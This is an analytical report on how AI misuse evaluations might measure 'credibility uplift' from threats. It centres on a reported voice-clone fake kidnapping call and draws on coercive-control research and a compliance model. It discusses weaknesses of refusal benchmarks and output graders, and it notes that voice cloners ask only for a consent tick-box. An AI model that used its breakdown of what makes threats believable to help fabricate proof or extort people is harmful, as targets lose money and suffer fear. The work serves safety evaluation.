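# Assessing AI misuse uplift when harm comes from credible threats

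## How a threat does harm, and what misuse tests count

Developers, government institutes and academics run AI misuse evaluations to estimate how much an AI system would help someone who wants to do harm, often before a model's release. Most of these evaluations look at what the model can produce, such as a protocol for growing a pathogen or working malware. Threats don't fit this approach well, because a threat can lose someone money or cause them distress even if it is never carried out, as long as the recipient believes it. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to count a model's ability to make threats believable alongside its ability to make dangerous things.

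### The Martinez call

*The Worst Day of My Life*, Deborah Del Mastro's (2026) written testimony to the US Senate, describes a call she answered in Martinez, California, on 14 May 2026 from a number with no caller name. A man said he had her daughter, asked whether the daughter had panic attacks, and put a crying, apologetic voice on the line, which Del Mastro recognised at once as her daughter's. He said that he worked for a Mexican drug cartel boss who did not care whom he killed, and that he wanted $20,000. He kept Del Mastro, and later her husband too, on the phone for five and a half hours while they drove between shops and wired $2,000, $500, $1,700 and $1,200 to Mexico. He then said the daughter was free at the front of a Walmart, but nobody was there. Del Mastro phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

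How much AI contributed is less certain than some headlines suggest. Del Mastro never mentions AI in the testimony, although the hearing, the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), was about AI. Quigley (2026) reported in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* that the voice was a clone, while Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) called the use of AI only "suspected". A frightened parent might also have mistaken a stranger's sobbing for her daughter's.

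If the voice was a clone, a test of harmful outputs would have examined a few seconds of audio in which a woman cries, says she is scared and sorry, and tells her mother she loves her. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gives a typical rubric for AI models that grade other models' answers, which counts a response as harmful if it contains "specific, actionable information enabling the described behavior". The clip contains no such information. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies a single grading prompt to six misuse benchmarks and gives the grader only the request and the response. In this case, neither would include the mother or the $5,400.

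Both rubrics are for text, so they apply only loosely to audio, and the verdict would also depend on the request. If the caller had typed that he wanted a voice for a fake kidnapping, a grader would have marked any compliance as harmful, but he probably didn't need to say so. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a Consumer Reports check of six voice-cloning products. For four of them, the user only had to tick a box claiming the legal right to clone the voice.

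People who log AI incidents start from the damage and work back to its cause. *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes a fake kidnapping call as an AI incident because the voice imitation directly caused the victim to lose thousands of dollars.

### Terms

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define *uplift* as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They propose to report it as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. The *baseline* is what the same person could achieve without the AI system under test. In the Martinez call, the baseline is what the same man could achieve with the same phone and cartel story but no clone. If he would have got the $5,400 anyway, the clone provided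 no uplift, however good it was. An *artifact* is a harmful thing that a model outputs or helps to make, such as malware, a weapon protocol or an abusive image.

A *threat* is a demand plus a stated bad consequence of refusing it. (Some philosophers, such as Anderson in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, also count announcements of harm that come with no demand.) The *threatener* makes the threat and the *target* receives it. Some threats also involve an *audience*, meaning third parties whose reaction the target fears. The Martinez call had no audience. In *sextortion*, someone threatens to expose real or fake sexual images of a person unless that person meets a demand. This threat works mainly because the target dreads what an audience, such as parents or classmates, will think.

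Threateners sometimes dress the demand up as a favour, and the Martinez caller did, telling the couple he was doing them one because they had been respectful. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry, supplies the standard way of sorting this out. A threat proposes to make someone worse off for refusing and an offer proposes to make them better off for agreeing, so everything hangs on the situation one compares with. Next to a daughter already in a cartel's hands, her release for cash looks like an offer. Next to what morality requires, which is that nobody holds her at all, it is a threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set up this comparison, held that where the two pictures diverge the right one is whichever the target prefers. That makes the caller's terms a threat. (Nozick called these comparison points "baselines" as well, which has nothing to do with the evaluators'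 use of the word.)

*Threat credibility* is how likely the target thinks it is that refusing will bring the stated consequence. The target can be nearly certain of this even when the real probability is zero. *Follow-through* means the threatener carries out the consequence. *Fabricated proof* is false evidence that the threatener holds, has done or can do what they claim. The voice on the line was fabricated proof, whether a machine or a person produced it. *Credibility uplift* is how much AI increases threat credibility, or the compliance and fear it causes.

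That definition includes fear because a threat can harm a target who doesn't comply. Kiener reports that most theorists treat "coerce" as a success verb, so that a robber whose victim walks away has coerced nobody, while others count use of the technique as coercion whether or not it works. An evaluator who counted only payments would be following the majority view, and would record no harm to a target who refused to pay and then spent months afraid.

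A *refusal policy* is the set of rules that determines which requests a model declines, answers in part or answers in full. The tick-box on a voice cloner is a very basic one. Much of what evaluators call safety testing checks a model's refusal policy. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers generally measure safety as refusal of harmful questions, though newer work also gives credit for a helpful answer, such as an explanation of why the model will not comply. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a class of "refusal benchmarks", sets of questions to which the only safe reply is to decline.

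### Three routes to harm

AI can contribute to harm by three routes. On the direct route, the artifact itself does the damage. Malware that locks a firm's files, for example, stops the firm from working regardless of what anyone there believes about the attacker. On the follow-through route, the threatener carries out the threat, as when a sextortion target refuses to pay and the threatener sends the images to the target's classmates. On the belief route, the target believes the threat and pays, obeys or suffers, but the threatened consequence never comes. The Martinez call belongs entirely to the belief route, because the caller had no captive to harm.

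Threats that are believed tend to be carried out less often. Anderson observes that kidnappers and others who make conditional threats have often failed if they have to carry them out. A mugger seldom has to prove that he would use his weapon, because everyone knows what earlier muggers have done. The Martinez caller relied on the cartels' reputation in the same way. An evaluator who counted only threats that were carried out would therefore find the least harm where threats had worked best.

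One output can cause harm by several routes at once. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) sets out seven kinds of harm from AI-made sexual images of children. An image that depicts a real child is an abusive artifact as soon as it exists, and the paper lists distress and repeated victimisation among its effects. The image can also be used for blackmail. Among reports of financial sextortion in which the tactics were identifiable, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual imagery of the child. If the threatener then circulates the image, the child is harmed further. A safeguard that stops the model from generating the image blocks all of these routes, which is a good reason to count artifacts. But a test for fabricated images would have found nothing in the other 89% of those reports, whatever part AI played in them, if any.

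### Threats, fraud and persuasion

The Martinez caller was lying, and Anderson's essay is largely about whether calling such a lie a threat adds anything to calling it fraud. He compares a bluff, in which a man credibly threatens an attack he does not intend to carry out, with a false warning that somebody else will attack. Both are lies that put pressure on the listener. Anderson thinks the bluff is often a much more serious imposition and likens the difference to the one between robbery and fraud. Both work on what the target believes, but a credible threat also exploits the threatener's power over the target and so narrows what the target can do.

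That distinction is less clear in Martinez. An ordinary bluffer could carry out his threat but doesn't intend to, whereas this caller held nobody, so his power over the parents was part of the lie. The case falls in the overlap, as do the fake kidnappings in the FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025), which describes them in a single headline as both extortion and scams.

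Cases outside the overlap between fraud and threats are easy to find. Arshad recounts that in 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million after a video call on which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues were all deepfakes. This fraud used much the same technology, but nobody threatened the worker, who thought the instruction was genuine. Sextortion involves a threat but no fraud when the perpetrator has the images and intends to send them.

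*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) sorts influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works openly, through "irresistible incentives" such as an imminent threat of physical harm. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion, which gives reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents the facts. Deception is a special case of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

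El-Sayed and colleagues left physical coercion out of their study. They explained in a footnote that AI was not yet capable of coercion by violence, force or credible threats, though advances in robotics might change that. This assumes that the AI system itself makes the threat, but a person can use a cloned voice to make a threat without any robotics.

A threat can coerce someone only if they believe it. Persuading them to believe a false threat is deception, which this scheme counts as manipulation. After that, the target may reason perfectly well, and paying was sensible given what Del Mastro believed.

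### Whether counting artifacts is enough

One view is that artifact counts already capture most of the danger. The most dangerous artifacts can hurt many people whatever those people believe. Many threats also involve an artifact that existing tests would catch, such as a fabricated sexual image or ransomware (malware that locks or steals data so that its operator can demand payment). Output tests have also begun to cover threats themselves. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, covers image-based coercion, threats from anonymous platforms, and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) as a means of control. Finally, people made threats long before AI, so the baseline may be so high that a model adds little.

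A worry about measurement also motivates this view. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) points out that harmfulness, unlike accuracy on a closed question, is not directly observable in an output, and that small choices about the grading model or its prompt can substantially change the reported result. A third person's fear and belief are even harder for a grader to observe.

The opposing view is that these counts miss harm that needs no dangerous output. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether a model meaningfully increases the harmful actions its users can perform, instead of whether it ever emits dangerous content. They complain that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful outputs from a model, ends as soon as such content appears. With a clip like the one in Martinez, such content might never appear, and the testers would find no problem.

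*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. In most tasks, people discussed a policy, financial or health question with a model that was covertly arguing for one answer. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The researchers conclude that benchmarks alone cannot measure manipulation, because its success depends on how the other person responds. The same should be true of threats, but this is an analogy, because the study distinguishes coercion from manipulation and none of its participants faced a threat.

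Some of the disagreement arises because evaluators have different behaviours in mind. Under Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry's framework for judging the likelihood of misuse, summarised by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, evaluators ask whether a system can perform a given behaviour at all, how well it does so, and whether anyone uses it that way in the real world. A laboratory can use recordings to test how well a system clones a voice, but recordings are only the first step in testing how well it can convince a parent that a kidnapping has happened.

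*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, from a model's scores on hacking benchmarks, how much the model would help ransomware groups that attack small and medium-sized firms. The step at which the victim pays was among the most disputed. Some experts expected AI to make attackers more persuasive, particularly in countries where English is not the main language. Others replied that firms pay or refuse according to company policy, and that law enforcement has professional negotiators far better than any AI. Many felt that a hacking score was a poor guide to whether a victim would pay.

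## Separating a threat into parts that can be assessed

The cybersecurity experts found payment hard to forecast partly because it comes at the end of a threat. Before a victim pays, someone has to make a demand, name a consequence and convince the victim that it will follow. An AI system might help a great deal with one of these steps and not at all with the others. Researchers on partner violence were separating threats into parts like these long before AI evaluators had reason to. They study *coercive control*, a continuing pattern of demands, threats, surveillance and punishment by which one person dominates another.

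In 2005 Mary Ann Dutton and Lisa Goodman published a step-by-step model of coercion between partners. Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt turned it into a questionnaire for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, in *Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence* (2005).

### French and Raven's bases of power

Dutton and Goodman built on a theory that John French and Bertram Raven published in 1959. French and Raven defined social power as one person's potential to influence another. The person with power is called the "agent", who is always human in this literature, and the other person is the target. They listed five bases of power. *Coercive power* is the ability to impose things the target doesn't want or take away things the target wants. *Reward power* is the ability to give wanted things or remove unwanted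 ones. *Legitimate power* depends on the target's sense of obligation, *referent power* on the target's identification with the agent, and *expert power* on the target's belief in the agent's skill. In 1965, Raven added a sixth base, *informational power*, the ability to supply knowledge.

Coercive and reward power get people to act without changing their private beliefs or values, so they work only if the agent can find out what the target did. Someone who obeys only to avoid punishment has no reason to continue once nobody can check, whereas a patient who trusts her doctor takes the pills at home with nobody watching. A threat does depend on one narrow belief, the target's belief about what the agent will do.

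Raven later separated coercion from force. Force leaves the target no choice, while a person facing a threat can still refuse and risk the threatened harm. He also distinguished the means of influencing someone from the attempt to do it and from the outcome. This second distinction is useful for AI because a system could increase the number of coercion attempts without making any one of them more likely to succeed. An evaluator who counted threatening messages would measure only the attempts.

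### From setting the stage to punishment

Dutton and colleagues use *setting the stage* to describe the part of the model that comes before any particular threat. An abuser may have taught his partner to expect punishment, created or exploited a weakness such as debt or illness, worn down her resistance, or made her dependent on him. In their example, a man warns his girlfriend that he will "give her what she deserves" if she looks at another man. The words are vague, but she knows what they mean because he once beat her and held a knife to her throat over what he thought was a flirtatious look at his friend. This preparation is common in violent relationships but not essential, since a serious enough threat can work without it.

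The next part is the *demand*. It can be explicit or as vague as "You know what you need to do". After some years it may go unsaid, and abused women often report that they "just knew" what their partner expected. Some demands are for a result instead of an act, such as not making the partner angry, and nobody can reliably comply with those.

The *threatened consequence* has to matter to this particular target. A man's threat to leave matters more to a new immigrant who depends on him for everything than to a wealthy American with plenty of friends. Dutton and colleagues call these circumstances the "social ecology" of coercion, and they think one can't decide whether something is coercion without knowing them. A woman who says she will call the police unless her partner puts down his weapon is backing a demand with a bad consequence, and most people would approve, but a grader who saw only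 her sentence could not tell it from an abuser's threat.

For the threat to be credible, the target also needs some reason to think that the threatener is able and willing to carry it out (the model adds "ready", which concerns timing). Past violence gives the target reason to believe all three, so a man who has seriously injured his partner needs to do little more to make a threat to kill her credible. Dutton and colleagues say that credibility can come "in an instant or cumulatively over the course of a relationship". Fabricated proof is part of this step because it can also give the target a reason to believe the threat.

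*Surveillance* follows from French and Raven's point about checking. Abusers can punish disobedience only if they know about it, so they phone repeatedly, read the car's odometer or question the children. The target's belief that someone is watching can be enough to make them comply, and some victims think their partner will simply find out.

The next part of the model is *threat appraisal*, or threat credibility, which is the target's estimate of how likely the threatener is to do what he says. Dutton and colleagues hold that coercion cannot occur without it. This estimate can long outlast the threat, since a person may arrange her life for years around a threat she assumes, rightly or wrongly, still stands. It may also be based on what other people did. A woman whose former partner beat her whenever he was angry may expect the same of a new one, and Dutton and colleagues comment that this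 may be reasonable even when it is inaccurate.

The *response* includes fear as well as behaviour, and people rarely just obey or refuse. In laboratory experiments with college students, the sociologist Linda Molm found that people complied more over time when punishment for refusing was likely, but that greater power to punish also brought more resistance. Goodman, Dutton and two co-authors found in 2003 that battered women both placated and resisted more as the violence grew worse. Resistance is therefore poor evidence that a threat was weak.

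The last part is *delivery* of the consequence, which is optional. When an abuser does deliver, the target becomes more likely to comply with the next demand. Stansfield and Williams (2021), in *Coercive Control Between Intimate Partners*, applied this idea to 6,488 people arrested for partner violence. They examined how death threats at the first arrest related to later non-fatal strangulation, which they treat as a way of making such threats more credible. Men were significantly more likely than women to persist in strangulation. As Anderson observed, a kidnapper who has to carry out his threat has usually failed. In a relationship that continues, however, carrying out a threat can make later ones more credible.

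### The questionnaire and its results

To write the questions, the researchers interviewed 18 people with recent experience of a violent relationship, including 10 who had been violent themselves. They also interviewed six professionals, read police reports and used transcripts of interviews with 32 violent women. They sent a draft to 220 specialists and got 94 usable sets of ratings. In 2004, they paid 757 adults in Washington and Boston $20 each to fill in a 28-page survey. They found these adults at family and domestic violence courts, a community college, a transitional housing programme, a treatment programme for batterers and a fast-food restaurant.

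The survey has separate scales for four parts of the model.

- **Demands:** 48 items in nine areas of life, including money, health, children and immigration.
- **Coercion:** 31 items on threatened consequences, which fall into harm to the respondent, harm to the partner himself or herself (such as suicide) and harm to others.
- **Surveillance:** 13 items, one of which is that the partner "just acted like he/she knew".
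- **Response:** 16 items, from giving in to calling the police.

Answers within each of the demand, coercion and surveillance scales were consistent. They also clustered as the researchers had predicted, according to confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical test of whether items group together as expected in theory. The response scale failed that test. The researchers had expected one cluster but found two, which they labelled direct responses (fighting back, pressing charges) and indirect responses. The indirect cluster included both doing what the partner wanted and refusing to do it. This fits Molm's finding and suggests that counting only who complied would lose a lot of information.

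People with higher coercion scores reported more demands, surveillance and violence. They also reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more fear and higher threat appraisals, with standardised regression coefficients of 0.42 to 0.45 (0 would mean no relationship). The coefficient for depression was 0.30. When the researchers controlled for physical, sexual and psychological violence, the relationship with depression disappeared and the others remained, for both men and women. The researchers concluded that the scale measured more than general distress. This is the most useful result in the report for an evaluator, because it links threats to fear and trauma even after accounting for the violence that came with them.

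The study used a convenience sample, so its percentages are weak evidence about the general population. The researchers call the links with trauma and fear "predictive validity", but respondents answered everything in one sitting, and frightened people may remember more threats. None of the four scales isolates credibility. The coercion questions ask whether the partner made the respondent *think* that he or she might do something if the respondent disobeyed. A "yes" means that there was a threat and that the respondent at least half believed it. Someone who heard a threat and dismissed it could honestly answer "no", as could someone who never heard one. The researchers measured appraisal with a separate instrument, and measuring what AI adds to credibility would also require one.

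Wilson (2019) tested the scale again in a master's thesis, *An Examination of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale*, using 76 Canadian undergraduates and 549 adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. She found support for the scale's validity and for its stability when the same people answered twice, and she proposed a shorter version. Her data were also self-reports about partners.

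### Counting assaults and counting outputs

The sociologist Evan Stark argues that the usual way of counting partner violence misses its main harm, a case restated in *Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019). By coercion, Stark means using force or threats to make someone do or not do a particular thing. Control is less direct, and means depriving, exploiting and commanding someone, for instance by managing her money, time and friendships, until she obeys without any specific threat. Stark says a victim of both lives in a "condition of unfreedom". Police and courts that treat each assault separately see a series of minor injuries and miss this loss of liberty.

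Stark and Hester have striking evidence that this happens. In Northumberland, more than 96% of police calls about domestic abuse ended without a conviction or punishment. Officers treated each call as new, so a man was no more likely to face a sanction after his fiftieth offence than after his first. The official crime survey for England and Wales, meanwhile, counted no more than six crimes per victim. When the sociologist Sylvia Walby and her colleagues removed that cap, they found that violent crime against women had been rising since 2009, because more of the victims were women whom someone had attacked again and again. And in Finland, older women whose partners had not assaulted them for ten years on average reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners still did. (Age may explain some of that.)

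An evaluator who grades AI outputs one at a time is in much the same position as those officers, and will pass fifty requests from one user if each looks harmless on its own. The comparison is limited, because an output, unlike an assault, hurts nobody until a person uses it. Adding up outputs therefore doesn't give a total of harm. Outputs are also harder to connect than assaults, which police can link through the victim's name. Someone testing a model before release has no victim to link them through, and a real user could spread requests over several products.

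Much of the unfreedom Stark describes comes from control, which needs no threat at the time. His argument therefore supports looking at patterns, but it doesn't show that credible threats should be counted separately. The fear results from Dutton and colleagues are better evidence for counting them separately.

Some of Stark's critics, including Walby and her colleague Jude Towers, want to keep counting assaults. They argue that surveys should stick to legally defined violence so that different researchers can compare figures, and that folding assaults into a general pattern could hide the increase Walby had uncovered. She uncovered it by counting more thoroughly. The problems with the counts were the cap and the failure to link incidents to people. Tests of AI outputs have the same advantage as assault counts, because two laboratories can grade the same answers and compare results.

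Others doubt that courts can handle patterns at all. One could in theory photograph a typical crime as it happens, but not a loss of liberty. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence in 2015. Between January 2016 and June 2017, police made 3,937 arrests under the new law, and 666 of them led to charges. Stark and Hester, who acknowledge a stake in these policies, attribute the law's selective use partly to a steep learning curve, but the low number of charges also fits what the critics predicted.

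### What belongs in the measure

Researchers often use the term "coercive control" but measure different things. Dutton and colleagues count an insult or a raised voice as coercion only if it signals punishment for disobedience. *Coercive Control in Police Reports of Intimate Partner Violence* (Hilton, Eke and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,421 police reports on men who had attacked female partners. Its construct combines jealousy, psychological abuse, stalking and suicide threats with the man's controlling behaviour and attitudes, including his denial of the violence. Denial may well be a warning sign, but it isn't part of a threat. Andy Myhill, who re-analysed the crime survey for England and Wales, had only two questions to work with. He counted people whose partner had repeatedly belittled them until they felt worthless and had also frightened them with threats.

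Motive is another unsettled point. Michael Johnson, whose typology of violent couples prompted much of this work, classifies couples by whether one partner is driven by a wish to control the other. But Dutton and colleagues point out that his test measured tactics, not motives.

Definitions this loose make prevalence figures hard to use. A 2024 review, cited in the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration's guide for judges, found that between 7.5% and 28% of people in general population samples may have experienced coercive control. The reviewers thought such studies could not establish the true Australian figure. Wilson complains that the field has neither a shared theory nor a standard instrument. AI evaluators who measure "coercion" without first specifying which parts they mean could expect similarly wide-ranging results.

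The dispute over gender symmetry in partner violence shows that the answer depends heavily on what is counted. Some surveys of violent acts find that women and men hit their partners at about equal rates. Other research finds that men's violence is more severe and that women's is largely self-defence. Dutton and colleagues hoped that measuring coercion would help settle the dispute, and later work that separated controlling violence from ordinary fights found a wide gap between women and men. When Johnson and his co-authors re-analysed a US survey, 22% of women reported controlling violence from a former husband and 5.4% of men reported it from a former wife. The figures for violence without control were much closer, at 7.4% of women and 3.9% of men. Among people who reported abuse, Myhill classed 30% of the women and 6% of the men as victims of controlling violence.

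Men are targets too, despite the gap. AIJA summarises a 2021 Australian survey of 1,261 people who identified as victims of coercive control, including 206 men whose accounts closely resembled what women describe. Because respondents identified themselves, the survey can't be used to estimate how common this is. The kind of threat can also differ between men and women. In the sample that Dutton and colleagues recruited, 38% of women and 18% of men said that their partner had made them think he or she would scare them if they disobeyed. Men more often reported threats of arrest (17%, compared with 8% of women).

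Coercive control seems to predict later violence. Hilton and colleagues checked later police records for their cases and found that it was associated with both whether new assaults occurred and how severe they were, though they want further research with fuller measures, several sources of data and samples not limited to male offenders. Stark and Hester cite a study of 965 separated couples in Arizona whom courts had sent to mediation. Among women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had described moderate to high coercive control but little or no physical violence during the marriage. An assessor who counted only assaults during the marriage would have rated most of these women as low risk.

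A review team in New South Wales found that coercive and controlling behaviour preceded 99% of intimate partner homicides between 2008 and 2016. This frequently quoted figure needs care because it doesn't measure how likely a controlling relationship is to end in a killing. That likelihood must be very small if several per cent of the population have lived through such a relationship.

In partner abuse, the belief route and the follow-through route are hard to separate. The target believes the threat partly because of earlier violence, and a controlling partner is more likely than most to be violent again. An evaluator who classified such a threat as "belief only" because it had not yet been carried out would underrate it.

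### Threats from strangers online

Everything so far concerns couples. A partner has a history with the target, physical access and plenty of time, while a stranger on the internet starts with none of these and has to make the target believe the threat quickly.

The model leaves room for this, since it allows for coercion without earlier violence and for threats that become credible instantly. But Dutton and colleagues' example of instant credibility is an angry man holding a loaded gun to a woman's head. Someone making a threat by phone can't do that, so his credibility depends more on whatever evidence of ability he can send. Convincing fake evidence would matter most at this step.

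The Martinez call fits the parts fairly well. The cartels' reputation took the place of a shared history. The demand and the consequence were plain. The crying voice was the evidence of ability, and the caller could monitor whether the parents obeyed because they stayed on the line. In her appraisal, Del Mastro was almost certain the threat was real, and her response was to pay, though the caller could not have delivered on the threat. He had nothing resembling control in Stark's sense, and his hold on the couple ended when Del Mastro reached her daughter.

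Threats of exposure work better at a distance than threats of violence, because the threatener doesn't have to be near the target to carry them out. They are also common between partners. In the 2004 survey, 35% of respondents thought their partner might use personal information against them if they disobeyed, compared with 9% who thought their partner might try to kill them. A stranger who holds an image can also come back with new demands, as happens in sextortion, and the target may live under that threat for years, which is much closer to Stark's unfreedom than a single fraudulent phone call is.

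A stranger can also build a relationship with the target over time. A romance fraudster, for example, becomes a partner as far as the target knows. Cassandra Cross, Molly Dragiewicz and Kelly Richards interviewed 21 Australian victims of romance fraud and analysed their experiences using the concept of psychological abuse from domestic violence research (listed on the Queensland University of Technology's *Journal articles* page). The two kinds of threatener are better seen as ends of a range, and a chatbot that cheaply kept up months of affectionate conversation could presumably move a threatener from stranger towards partner.

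It is less clear how far the wider idea of coercive control extends. *Understanding Coercive Control Within and Beyond the Domestic Environment* (Burdett, 2023) draws on 20 interviews with survivors, professionals and one survivor's parent to argue that it also occurs in workplaces, communities and institutions. Burdett criticises English law for covering only people who are "personally connected". But workplaces still provide the shared history and daily contact that an online stranger lacks.

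The same parts apply to threats from strangers, though with different weights. The numbers can't be reused, because nobody in the 2004 survey answered questions about strangers, and the link between coercion scores and trauma can't be assumed to hold for them. The comparison suggests that credibility uplift would be largest for a stranger with no history. The target already believes a violent partner's threats, so fake evidence adds little to their credibility. This is a prediction from the model, and testing it would take experiments or case data.

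For each part of a threat, the table lists a question an evaluator could ask. The last column gives a first judgement of whether an AI model could affect the answer.

| Part of the threat | Question for the evaluator | Could an AI model affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the stage | What did the target already believe about the threatener, and how exposed was the target to this kind of harm? | Yes for a stranger, who has no real history with the target. Little for a partner with a record of violence. |
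| Demand | What does the threatener want, and could the target actually satisfy it? | Slightly. Most people can state a demand unaided, except perhaps in a foreign language. |
| Threatened consequence | How bad would the consequence be for this particular target? | Sometimes, mainly when the consequence involves an artifact such as a fabricated image. |
| Communicated ability and willingness | What evidence has the target seen that the threatener could and would do it? | Yes. Fabricated proof belongs here. |
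| Surveillance | Can the threatener tell whether the target complied, or does the target only think so? | Possibly, by making monitoring cheaper or the appearance of it more convincing. |
| Target's appraisal | How likely does the target think it is that refusing will bring the consequence? | Only through the other parts. Evaluators have to measure it in people, not in outputs. |
| Response | What did the target do, including partial compliance and resistance, and how afraid was the target? | Indirectly, and in both directions, since a model could also help a target to check a claim or find support. |
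| Delivery | Did the threatener carry out the consequence, and did that make later threats more believable? | Sometimes. Existing tests for harmful artifacts cover part of this. |

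## Estimating how belief turns a threat into harm

An evaluator who has listed the parts of a threat still needs an account of how belief leads to a payment, or to months of dread, to estimate how much more harm there would be if AI made one part more convincing. Economists and political scientists have been developing such accounts since the Cold War. They mostly had governments in mind, but much of their reasoning also applies to threats from a stranger on the phone.

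### Threats and assurances

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, Schelling distinguishes coercion from force, as Raven did. Like Anderson, he thinks a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, because the target reacts to the pain they expect. He adds that a kidnapping is still violent if the family pays and gets the victim back unharmed.

A threat also needs an *assurance*, a reason for the target to believe that complying will prevent the harm. "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will keep them alive, because otherwise they have no reason to stop. In another chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalls vaguely warning one of his children that he would get angry. The warning was having some effect until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", which meant that obeying could no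 longer prevent his anger.

A deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from doing something, while a compellent threat (Schelling's term) is meant to make the target do something. Someone making a deterrent threat can easily assure the target that compliance brings safety, because each day the target refrains and nothing happens confirms it. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the target can't know in advance that one concession will be the last. Someone who retreats a mile may be told to retreat another. Schelling remarks in passing that ordinary blackmailers also have trouble assuring their victims that the demands will end. Many threats between partners are deterrent, like that of the man who warned his girlfriend not to look at anyone else, while ransom calls and sextortion are compellent.

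According to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), later scholars wrote far more about threats than about assurances. They argue that a rational target considers both how likely the threatener is to follow through if the target resists and how likely he is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. They argue that power makes his threats more believable but his assurances less so, and they found the same pattern in a survey experiment about an imaginary dispute with China. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this conflict the "assurance dilemma" and uses it to explain why strong states get what they demand only about a third of the time.

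A blackmailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Showing a victim that he holds a large collection of their private pictures makes refusing look more dangerous, but it also makes paying look less useful, because he will still have the pictures afterwards. An evaluator who measured only how much AI raised victims' belief in the threat could therefore overestimate how many more of them would pay.

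### When a target complies

Both beliefs fit into a short formula. Let *q* be the chance, as the target sees it, that the consequence will come after a refusal, and *r* the chance that it will come anyway after compliance. Let *L* be how bad the consequence would be for the target and *D* what it would cost to meet the demand, both in money. Refusing has an expected cost of *q* × *L*. Complying costs *D* for certain, plus *r* × *L*. So the target does better by complying when

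(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *D*

Threat credibility, as defined earlier, is *q*. A target who expects further demands after paying can add them to *D*.

Suppose a target would give $20,000 to avoid the consequence and the threatener wants $500. (These numbers, like all the others in this model, are invented.) Complying makes sense once *q* exceeds *r* by more than 500 ÷ 20,000, or 0.025. A target who is sure that payment would settle the matter, so that *r* is zero, can therefore sensibly pay someone they think is almost certainly bluffing, as long as they see more than a one-in-forty chance that the threat is real.

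A rise in average belief is therefore also a poor guide to the change in payments. An AI tool might raise *q* by one percentage point for everyone in three groups of 1,000 people who all face this demand. In the first group, the gap between *q* and *r* goes from 0.02 to 0.03, and all 1,000 switch from refusing to paying. In the second, it goes from 0.20 to 0.21, and payments don't change because everyone would have paid anyway. In the third, it goes from 0.001 to 0.011, and nobody pays before or after. Real groups are mixed, so the effect depends on how many people were already just short of their own threshold. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) measured credibility separately from willingness to give in, and evaluators of AI would need to do the same.

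A high *q* does not guarantee payment either. Suppose a woman thinks a blackmailer has a 50% chance of posting her pictures if she refuses to pay (*q*) and a 48% chance if she pays (*r*), because she expects him to post them eventually either way. Paying $500 would lower the risk by only 0.02, so she refuses, but she is still about as frightened as a 50% risk warrants. Advice that paying rarely ends the matter raises *r*, so it can save people money without making them less afraid.

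### Adding up the harm

The harm from a threat is then a sum of three things:

Total harm = fear + compliance + follow-through

Fear covers the target's distress and whatever it leads to, such as missed work or a move to another town. Compliance covers what the target gives up, such as money, more images or obedience. Follow-through is the damage done if the threatened harm happens. In the Martinez call, follow-through was zero, compliance was $5,400, and fear was the hours two parents spent thinking their daughter might be killed.

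In a hypothetical case, three people receive the same $500 demand, and each suffers distress worth $3,000 (again illustrative). The first pays and hears no more, for a total harm of $3,500. The second refuses and hears no more, for a total of $3,000. The third refuses and the threatener follows through, which adds $20,000 of harm and brings the total to $23,000. The three cases add up to $29,500, of which a count of payments would record $500 and a count of carried-out threats $20,000.

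The expected loss, *q* × *L*, doesn't belong in the sum because it is the target's estimate, and the loss never occurs if the threatener is bluffing. The distress it causes is still harm, but putting a price on distress is contentious. An evaluator would do better to report the three terms separately than to argue over a single total, especially as AI can raise some while lowering others.

### Proof as a signal

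Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, shows how proof affects *q*. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how often the evidence turns up when the claim is true, divided by how often it turns up when the claim is false.

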